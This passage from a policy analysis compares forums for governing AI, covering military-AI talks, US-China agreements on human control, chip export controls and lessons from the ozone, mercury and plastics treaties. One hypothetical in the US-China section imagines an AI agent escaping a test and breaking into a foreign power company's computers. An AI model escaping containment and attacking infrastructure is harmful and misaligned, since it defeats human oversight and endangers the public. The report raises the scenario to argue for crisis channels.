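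These promises cover the endorsers' own conduct, but only how carefully they use AI. A country could keep all of them and still deploy as many autonomous weapons as it liked. The first version also called for human control over actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the revised version omitted this.

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 (79/239) and 2025 (80/58). RSIS disagrees with observers who blamed this new UN process for drawing support away from REAIM, because the same two countries were behind both and used the resolutions to take REAIM's ideas to more governments. The 2025 resolution called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026.

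Such resolutions are recommendations, so none passes the legal test, but the votes can still show where governments stand. In 2025 the General Assembly also adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states, whose conduct mattered most, all voted against it or abstained, even though it could not bind them.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

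The CCW is the only forum in this group that could produce a treaty. Its parties already have protocols on particular weapons, and they could add one on autonomous weapons without creating a new institution. They agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject and began informal meetings the next year. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

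The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could write down what an agreement might contain as long as they did not decide whether it would be binding. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government statement to UN consultations on these weapons, calls the wording a "carefully crafted formula". It also observes that the talks began with a concern about the future, which has since become a present one.

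The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and revised a "rolling text" from one session to the next. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains a provisional definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system and a warning that no part has consensus until the whole text does. A government could therefore accept a paragraph one year and withdraw its agreement the next.

By September 2025, 42 countries thought the text was good enough to start negotiations. Brazil made a statement on their behalf, which they submitted to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties that November. The organisers had already cut that meeting from three days to one. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, it lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate. The parties gave the experts two more five-day sessions in 2026.

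Support continued to grow, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries favoured using the text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An automatic United Nations transcript records the experts' Dutch chair telling a preparatory committee that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

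That consensus was weaker than it sounds. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that references to human control did not create new legal standards or require constant direct control of a weapon, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye has endorsed REAIM's Pathways to Action, so, like the great powers, it accepts principles on military AI but not a treaty.

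Two proposals for the next mandate appeared in October. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028. His plan would have given the negotiators 50% more time each year than the experts had in 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution on autonomous weapons. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) took the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

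The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to make the decision. They disagreed about whether the existing laws of war were enough. Those laws already forbid commanders to attack civilians or cause them excessive harm, whatever the weapon. Russia argued that they therefore cover autonomous weapons too, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Most governments replied that the existing rules were written on the assumption that a person would choose the target. They wanted the law to specify what a person must still decide when software makes that choice. Jurist reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group.

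The consensus rule gave opponents control over the procedure as well as the outcome. The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates then argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November.

The final compromise kept Schialer's two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol. When the experts finish their text, they are to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. In a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" on the use of these weapons. The ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).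 A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

All of these reactions are reasonable. The experts have had a text for two years, and now they have a deadline and permission to turn it into an instrument. This is more than REAIM or the UN's Global Dialogue can offer. But the instrument can become a protocol only if the United States, Russia and every other opponent drop their objections by the end of 2028. Even then, the protocol would bind only the countries that accept it. A military power can therefore weaken the text during the negotiations and then refuse to join.

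Türkiye's delegate defended the consensus rule, saying that CCW discussions were most productive under it and that any document should capture where states agree. The rule also helps avoid a treaty that leaves out the main military powers and so restrains the wrong countries. Still, The News International reported that some observers and former military officials, frustrated with the rule, have suggested a new process outside the CCW. About 100 countries might join such a process, as others did to ban landmines in the 1990s. Their treaty could pass the legal and own-conduct tests quickly, but it would fail the coverage test given states' current positions.

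### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can make an agreement with each other without anyone else's consent. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting. It was the first time the two leaders had jointly endorsed a limit on how their own armed forces would use AI.

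The limit was narrow. If an AI system warns of incoming missiles and a president has only minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but the warning strongly influences it. The statement did not address that problem or give either country a way to check on the other.

The United States and China affirmed human control in Lima, yet neither supported the General Assembly's resolution on AI and nuclear weapons a year later. This suggests that the small format helped but doesn't prove it, because the American president had changed and the resolution contained more than the sentence from Lima. Still, it fits the argument that rivals can sometimes accept a point in two-way talks that they would resist in a larger forum.

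The two presidents next agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit in September 2026. Both appear in a White House fact sheet and a one-page statement from China's foreign ministry. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's statement also mentions a memorandum on preventing crises between the two armed forces.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might take this for an American attack. If American officials called promptly, they could explain that it was an accident, and perhaps how to stop the agent. But the channel fails the own-conduct test because it would not require either side to prevent such accidents. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents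 are serious enough to report, or what each government would have to tell the other.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. Regular meetings of officials would help with that and would also give the two countries some of what UNEP supplied for ozone, especially if the same people kept working on the same text.

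The dialogue may not have met. Both governments expected a session by November. In October their officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the next presidential meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's interview the next day concerned what the presidents had agreed, and AsiaOne's coverage of it does not mention a session of the dialogue. The presidents' meeting does not replace the dialogue, which was supposed to let officials work through the details.

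The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is also weaker than for the earlier agreements. The Lima statement and the September results appear in documents from both governments, while the terms from Shenzhen come from Bessent's remarks on television. He did say "when it says that both sides agree", which may mean that he had a written text in mind. Without the wording, it is hard to know what the two sides accepted, because Bessent described it in three ways:

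- humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

If a general orders an attack by 200 drones that choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the last version because a human launched it, but breaks the first because nobody took part in deciding whom to strike. Whether it satisfies the middle version depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target for ten minutes or one who approves a list of 50 at a glance. The Red Cross uses the phrase "meaningful human control" to try to exclude the second officer.

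Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. He may be right about its narrowest version, which would require militaries to give up little because few commanders want software to start a war without them. Broader versions would be harder to keep because a drone that has to wait for a human may lose to one that does not, especially if the enemy is jamming its radio link. This raises Brekelmans' dilemma again.

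Verification would also be difficult. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and an operator could remove the requirement with a software update. Inspectors might examine records of who approved each strike, but armed forces would be reluctant to show a rival how they choose targets. The two governments could begin by exchanging their rules on human approval, which would at least show whether they meant the same thing by the term.

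Presidents Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish the Shenzhen terms there, with definitions of "major" and "involved". Turning the terms into a treaty would take longer, because a US treaty normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

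## The case for coalitions that control the supply of chips

Controls on chips need neither a treaty nor China's consent. Each government can restrict what its own companies export, and a few governments together control most of what a frontier developer has to buy. Supporters of this approach would start with those governments and use their control over supply to influence how other countries develop AI.

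### Why a few suppliers have so much influence

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands or more specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan. TSMC's factories depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most precise type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. ASML also leads the market for the next most precise type, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and its competitors in that market are Japanese.

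The few governments that control the supply of chips can act quickly. The Dutch government announced controls on chipmaking equipment on 8 March 2023 and had them in force by 1 September. UNEP's ozone talks took six years to produce limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Export controls are also easier to enforce than most rules on AI, because chips are physical goods. An exporter needs a licence, customs officers can inspect shipments, and a company that lies about the buyer risks prosecution. Monitoring is simpler because so few factories make advanced chips. The Europeans made the same point about CFC factories in the ozone talks.

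The most ambitious claim is that controlling supply gives leverage for a later agreement. Data centres need new chips every few years, so suppliers could sell only to countries that accept safety rules. This might also deal with havens, since a company that moved abroad to escape a limit on training would have trouble buying chips there.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already have a forum for coordinating export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since 1996 it has covered conventional arms and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia. China and Taiwan do not take part.

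Participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of goods to control, but each puts the lists into its own law and decides which sales to allow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes the group's guidelines as a basis for "decision-making at the national level". No participant can block another's sale, whereas in CoCom, the Western group that coordinated controls during the Cold War, one member could veto an ally's export to the Soviet bloc.

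The group works by consensus, so any participant can keep an item off the lists or a country out of the group. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document that says Russia blocked the country's entry, although it meets the conditions. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, reports that a Russian veto also kept several additions off the lists. The chair's summary of that year's changes mentions lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, but not chips.

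Other governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own, as the EU did in September 2025 when it updated its list of dual-use goods. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the update covers some risks on which EU members could agree unanimously but the export-control groups could not. Wassenaar's experts can still work out precise technical definitions that governments then adopt without Russia, but a coalition that wants to restrict chips has to make its decisions elsewhere.

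### American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American equipment makers stood to lose business to Dutch and Japanese competitors, so the United States asked those two governments to impose similar controls. The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023 but did not publish it. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* warned that parts of it might never become public, such as a decision to refuse by default licences that Dutch officials had previously judged case by case.

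The visible results are national regulations. Japan issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect two months later. The Netherlands required exporters of certain machines to get a licence from September 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). The minister responsible, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited national security, because the chips these machines make can contribute to advanced military applications. A year later, the Dutch extended the requirement to more types of deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

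Neither country's rules single out China. The Dutch government calls its controls "country-neutral", and CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that Japan's apply regardless of destination. In practice, their effect depends largely on which licences officials grant. The rules apply only to exports, so they do not limit what Dutch or Japanese companies do with the same machines at home.

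The allies now disagree about who should decide on further controls. In April 2026, American senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that the bill would cover immersion DUV machines, an advanced type of DUV equipment, and support for machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls.

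The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had also voiced serious concerns, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Chinese state media have an interest in publicising this quarrel, but other reports make the Dutch position clear enough.

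The Dutch accept that some chipmaking machines should not go to China, but they object to the United States making the decision for them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to settle a dispute about tighter limits, while the three chip allies have no common text and no agreed procedure for amending one.

### American rules on chips and computing power

The United States can act alone to control the chips themselves, since it claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. But for several years its controls focused on where chips went and who received them, so a Chinese laboratory that could not import an Nvidia chip could rent one in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet.

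A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Officials will review applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

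*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for what counts as significant as 12 million units of *total processing performance*. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

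Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese laboratory. Their combined score is about 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a licence. If the laboratory rents 700, the score is about 11.1 million and this part of the rule does not apply. If the operator split the 1,000 chips between two sites but ran them as a single system, the supplier would still need a licence, because linked data centres are counted together. A data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies after buying its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that was already providing them with this much computing power has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

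The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt there if they or their suppliers meet reporting requirements. The Bureau threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. The UN has no comparable leverage against havens.

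The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Other governments did not negotiate the rule, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. The document justifies the restrictions by citing uses such as weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, so the rule is a clear case of securitization.

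The United States still sells some chips to China. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for licences. Buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists other conditions, including a ban on restricted military uses. The exports' total processing performance also cannot exceed half that of the AI products shipped to American customers for domestic use.

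### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States also launched a larger group, Pax Silica, to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its founding declaration is non-binding. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, lists the seven founding signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more joined around a summit in Washington in June 2026, among them the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Tanner and colleagues report that this brought the total to 24, with Taiwan endorsing the principles separately. ITIF counted 25 by August.

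This looks like the supplier coalition that advocates want, since it includes almost every important producer of chips and chipmaking machines. But critics complain that it has no public plan, and its subject has caused confusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that some people in India saw it as a group for semiconductor suppliers, or as a "club" that could cut off supplies to outsiders. The US State Department has consistently presented it as more about AI than semiconductors.

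Its funding so far is modest. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money is for a system that certifies where chips and minerals come from and speeds up their shipment, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The stated purpose is faster trade, but a reliable record of where chips go could one day help inspectors verify a treaty.

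Membership does not protect a country from American controls. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet the November rule listed it among the five countries that need licences. The Netherlands had been a member for less than six months when it had to defend ASML against the MATCH Act.

The group has also shown little interest in limiting AI. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A coalition with this policy is unlikely to demand strict safety rules from its customers.

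### The comparison with the Montreal Protocol

Supporters of chip controls can point to the Montreal Protocol, which also restricted trade with non-members. But its members accepted the same limits, and a country could escape the restrictions by joining or by showing that it complied. The table shows how the chip measures compare on both conditions.

| Measure | What it restricts | Limit on members' own AI development | Could China qualify? |
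|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Exports of listed arms and dual-use goods | None | Only if all 42 participants agree |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Exports of chipmaking machines | None | Only for licences on particular exports |
| American conditions for H200 sales | Chip exports to China | None | Individual buyers can, within the volume cap |
| American remote-access rule | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | None | Only for licences, case by case |
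| Pax Silica | Nothing, since the declaration is non-binding | None | No clear route |

None of these measures limits the members' own AI development, so all of them fail the own-conduct test, even those with full legal force. The Montreal Protocol's limits were percentages of a fixed 1986 level, so they forced the total down. The cap on H200 sales to China is a percentage of what American customers receive, so if American purchases double, the amount that China may buy doubles too. The cap preserves an American lead but does not limit how much computing power either country can accumulate.

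The measures also give China little reason to change its policy on AI safety. Under the remote-access rule, whether a company needs a licence depends on where it or its parent has its headquarters. A Chinese laboratory that allowed foreign inspectors to test its models would need the same licence as one that refused. Officials could take its cooperation into account, but the laboratory could not be sure they would.

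Even so, these controls could become part of an agreement like the Montreal Protocol. The supplier states would have to limit their own training of frontier models, then offer chips to any country that accepted and kept to the same limits. They already have much of what they would need to enforce this, including licences, customer checks and a measure of computing power, but they have not decided to restrain themselves. The ozone negotiators wrote trade restrictions and limits into one text, whereas the chip coalition has begun with trade restrictions alone.

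### Chip access as a reward for safety rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and check whether each country enforced them. It would certify each country as a whole and leave the national government to regulate its own companies. Civil aviation works in a similar way, with international audits of how well governments supervise their airlines.

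Participating countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips, and the organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification. This is much closer to the Montreal Protocol than the existing controls are, because members would have to meet the standards themselves and China could qualify on the same terms as anyone else.

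The proposal has practical difficulties. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell whether an uncertified AI model helped to design it. If the United States refused certification, other countries would have to either give up a large share of the software they use or admit that the rules did not apply to the leading producer. Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a government could avoid it by moving a project into its defence ministry.

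The nearest official attempt was the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up a worldwide system of licences for advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, said the rule aimed to give the most advanced models and large groups of chips to destinations willing to accept certain safety and security measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security spoke of building "secure ecosystems" for the spread of AI. The conditions were mainly meant to prevent theft and diversion, but they established the principle that a buyer could earn access by its conduct.

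The United States never enforced the rule. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. The conditions for H200 sales keep part of the idea, since a Chinese buyer can earn a licence by screening its customers. They do not require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or limit how it trains them. In 2026 the United States was trading chip access for promises about security, but had so far asked for little on AI safety.

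### Domestic substitutes and trust

Critics reply that controls destroy the leverage they are supposed to create. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to use worse domestic ones. If it cannot buy them, Chinese chipmakers gain a guaranteed market and the income to improve. In the Global Times article *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts argue that the restrictions only make China stronger.

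Substitutes for CFCs made limits easier to accept, and they did far less damage to the ozone layer. But a Chinese substitute for an American chip can train the same dangerous model, and the better Chinese chips get, the less China loses by refusing an agreement.

An offer of chips could lose its value as China's own production grows. Suppose China has 15 units of computing power and suppliers offer to sell it enough chips to reach 30 if it accepts limits on how it uses them. Joining would bring it ten more units than staying out if domestic factories could take it only to 20 in the same period, but would leave it with less computing power if they could take it to 35. China might still join to secure limits on American laboratories, but that incentive does not depend on export controls.

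The 2026 evidence does not establish how fast this is happening. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States still had about five times as much computing power in the largest AI supercomputers as China, nearly four years after the first major controls. But those figures cannot show what China's share would have been without controls, or how good its own chips will be in five years. Global Times is state media and has an obvious reason to call the policy futile. China's government would have little reason to want the restrictions lifted if they only made China stronger.

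Selling Chinese companies second-tier chips is a possible compromise because it gives them less reason to switch to domestic suppliers, but it also helps them train better models now. The American government has to weigh these effects whenever it changes the conditions of sale.

The effect on trust is mixed too. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and by Bessent's account they still agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Controls therefore have not stopped the two governments from reaching modest, non-binding understandings. A binding limit on training would be harder to agree on, because inspectors would probably need to know how many advanced chips each country had and where they were. China would be reluctant to share this with a government that could use it to find and close gaps in its export controls.

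The damage is easier to see among allies. Jetten plans to raise the MATCH Act with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami this month. French President Emmanuel Macron has said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure.

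## Does a single host make a binding agreement more likely?

Proposals for where to negotiate over AI assume that the choice of forum affects the result. Supporters of a single host usually cite the ozone treaties, but those treaties might have succeeded for reasons that had little to do with UNEP. Participants and researchers have also credited skilled leaders, a network of scientists, and the interests of the countries that made CFCs. If those interests determined the outcome, giving AI talks a host like UNEP would change much less than supporters hope.

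### Leaders and scientists

Two of the main participants wrote accounts of the talks. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick gives much of the credit to UNEP and to Tolba, but he also argues that a major country can build a consensus by taking the lead. Tolba's *Global Environmental Diplomacy* (1998), written with the UNEP lawyer Iwona Rummel-Bulska, stresses informal consultations of the kind he held in 1987. Both men had reasons to rate leadership highly because they were assessing their own. The drafts support them to some extent, because Tolba inserted the figures that became the 50% cut. But the drafts cannot show whether governments would have accepted a similar number from someone else.

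Peter Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) emphasises the role of an *epistemic community*, a group of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what governments should do about it. In Haas's account, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence on CFCs, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them work out their policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of this network, includes Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, who first warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, and Joseph Farman, who co-discovered the ozone hole. It also includes Benedick, so the network and leadership explanations partly describe the same people.

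The network helps explain why governments with different interests could work from similar estimates, but it explains the timing less well. Rowland and Molina published their warning in 1974, and eleven years later the governments in Vienna still would not accept any limits.

UNEP still mattered under both explanations. Tolba could call meetings and circulate drafts because he ran the organisation, and its scientific committee gave researchers a way to reach the negotiators. The experts behind the two international reports on AI might become a similar network, but they do not yet have an ally in the American government like Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator in the ozone talks. The American officials who speak about AI at the UN have rejected both global governance and the UN's scientific panel.

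### Predicting a country's position from its interests

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, pay less attention to individuals. Their article, published in an encyclopedia volume that Tolba edited, restates a theory they first tested in 1994. They predict a country's position from how much it would suffer from the pollution (its *ecological vulnerability*) and how much it would have to spend to reduce the pollution (its *abatement cost*).

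| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander: little reason to care either way | Pusher: demands strict rules |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it expensive |

The 1994 study tested this on the Montreal Protocol and a 1985 protocol on acid rain, whose parties promised to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30%. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used numerical data to sort countries into the four groups, dividing them at a threshold or at the average, and then compared each group with what its governments had supported.

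The predictions were largely right for ozone, but for acid rain only the pushers behaved as expected, and most countries in the other groups were passive. Even for ozone, there were two serious misses. The method classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks, and the United States had proposed the deepest cuts of all.

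Ian Rowlands applied the theory to climate policy in 1995 and found that 11 of 24 countries acted as it predicted. He allowed for three kinds of response, so random guessing would have got about eight right. Interviews that Kawashima published in 1997 may help explain the poor result. In Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, political leaders had pushed for emission cuts whatever the evidence or the cost, and pressure from other EU countries had influenced British policy.

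Sprinz and Vaahtoranta argue that international institutions cannot be the main cause of environmental policy, because they do not explain why governments react so differently to the same problem. This is a good argument about governments' positions, but much of a host's work begins after those positions are set. In April 1987, the United States wanted cuts that might reach 95%, and the European Community would accept 20%. The theory does not predict whether they would agree on 50% or leave without an agreement.

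Costs can also change while governments negotiate. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries accepted stricter ozone rules as the cost of cutting CFCs fell, and that countries hoping to sell the new technology favoured strict rules. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, thinks this gave companies a central role, and that researchers who see regulation as forcing companies to innovate are only partly right. IISD says the protocol would have failed without alternatives to CFCs, but that it also gave industry a stable basis for planning its research into them.

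The theory predicts that a binding agreement on AI would be hard to reach. Most countries have no frontier laboratory, so limits would cost them little, and those that fear the technology should be pushers. The United States and China would bear most of the cost. They would be intermediates if their leaders thought advanced AI seriously endangered their own countries, and draggers otherwise. Perceptions of danger can change quickly, so a bad accident might turn them from draggers into intermediates.

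*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar argument about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to this argument, the superpowers could agree on the treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other, and an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's table gives each country a fixed cost, whatever other countries do. It therefore leaves out the prisoner's dilemma over AI, in which the United States and China might each refuse a limit that applied only to itself but accept one that applied to both.

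### The same host with mercury and plastics

UNEP has hosted other treaty talks since 1987, so one can see how much results vary under the same host.

The UN Environment Programme's Governing Council ordered talks on mercury in February 2009, after the new Obama administration dropped American opposition to a binding treaty. Delegates met five times between June 2010 and January 2013, and governments adopted the Minamata Convention in October 2013. The convention bans new mercury mines and the manufacture of many products containing mercury, such as certain batteries and lamps. The United States and China have joined. The convention therefore passes the legal, own-conduct and coverage tests, although its rules on small-scale gold mining are looser.

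The talks on plastic pollution have gone badly. The UN Environment Assembly, which replaced the Governing Council, ordered them in March 2022, and governments aimed to finish by the end of 2024. They missed that date in Busan, South Korea. They failed again in Geneva in August 2025, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) describes.

In February 2026 delegates to the plastics treaty talks met for one day and elected Julio Cordano of Chile as their new chair. IISD notes that they did not negotiate on the substance. There is still no treaty. According to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, heads of delegation will discuss a new paper by Cordano this month, and formal talks will resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

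| | Montreal Protocol | Minamata Convention | Plastics talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 1985: a protocol on CFCs, with a draft in 1987 | 2009: a binding treaty on mercury | 2022: a binding treaty covering the "full life cycle" of plastic |
| Decision rule | Drafts left disputed points in brackets for the final conference | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort | The same rule on paper, but in dispute |
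| Leading producers | United States wanted deep cuts, European Community small ones | United States and China accepted limits | United States and Saudi Arabia oppose limits on production |
| Time from mandate to adoption | 2 years 4 months | 4 years 8 months | 4 years 9 months so far |

As the last row shows, the plastics talks have taken only about a month longer than the successful talks on mercury. Their lateness alone is not a good reason to expect them to fail, but their disagreements are more worrying.

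*Comparison Table on the Rules of Procedures to negotiate a Plastics Treaty* (2022) shows that the mercury and plastics talks have almost identical rules for making decisions. Delegates must make every effort to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

In Paris in May 2023, Saudi Arabia challenged the voting rule, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China. Eco-Business' *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* reports that Saudi Arabia refused to continue until the rule was put in brackets, which usually mark disputed text. UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) records the compromise. The draft rules apply provisionally, but members disagree about whether this one does, and they will "recall this lack of agreement" if anyone invokes it. An attempt to vote on the treaty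 would therefore begin with an argument about whether voting was allowed.

Trash Hero's *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), a campaign brief, argues that the possibility of a vote leads to compromise, usually without anyone voting. This is plausible, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain. The talks on the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, two earlier treaties on hazardous chemicals, had the same two-thirds rule. Delegates in the plastics talks do vote on other matters. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they held a secret ballot in February when they could not agree on a chair.

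However, voting might not have produced limits on plastic production. About 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth of production. If all 183 states that attended the Geneva session voted, a two-thirds majority would require 122 votes. Abstentions do not count, so 100 votes would be enough if no more than 50 countries voted against. Even then, the United States and Saudi Arabia could stay out of the treaty.

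Many governments think the phrase "full life cycle" in the plastics treaty's mandate obviously includes production, while others insist that the treaty cannot cover it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some delegates admitted in informal talks that their reading was legal and political, not scientific, and cited each country's right to exploit its natural resources. The ozone negotiators also argued over their mandate, but mainly about adding halons to a treaty that everyone agreed would cover CFCs, whereas the plastics negotiators disagree about whether the main limit, on production, belongs in the treaty at all.

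Cordano's paper includes optional wording that would exclude production, or only the amount produced, from the treaty. Another optional clause would let countries take any measures they considered necessary for national security. Governments can evidently ask for security exemptions in an environmental forum too.

The Geneva session also tests the leadership explanation, because Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, then the chair, tried something like Tolba's method. With two days left, he closed the working groups and issued his own text. Many delegates complained that it disregarded their work. About 15 countries then spent the final day working privately on a package that covered production, finance, plastic products and decision-making. Vayas issued a revised text just before one in the morning, and about four hours later the talks had failed. Delegates left with four versions of the treaty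 and no agreement on which to use next.

Some delegates doubted Vayas's ability to guide the talks, so a better chair might have got further. The number of countries may also have mattered, since more than three times as many attended as in Montreal. But Tolba had to find a compromise between two proposed cuts, while Vayas faced governments that refused to discuss production cuts at all.

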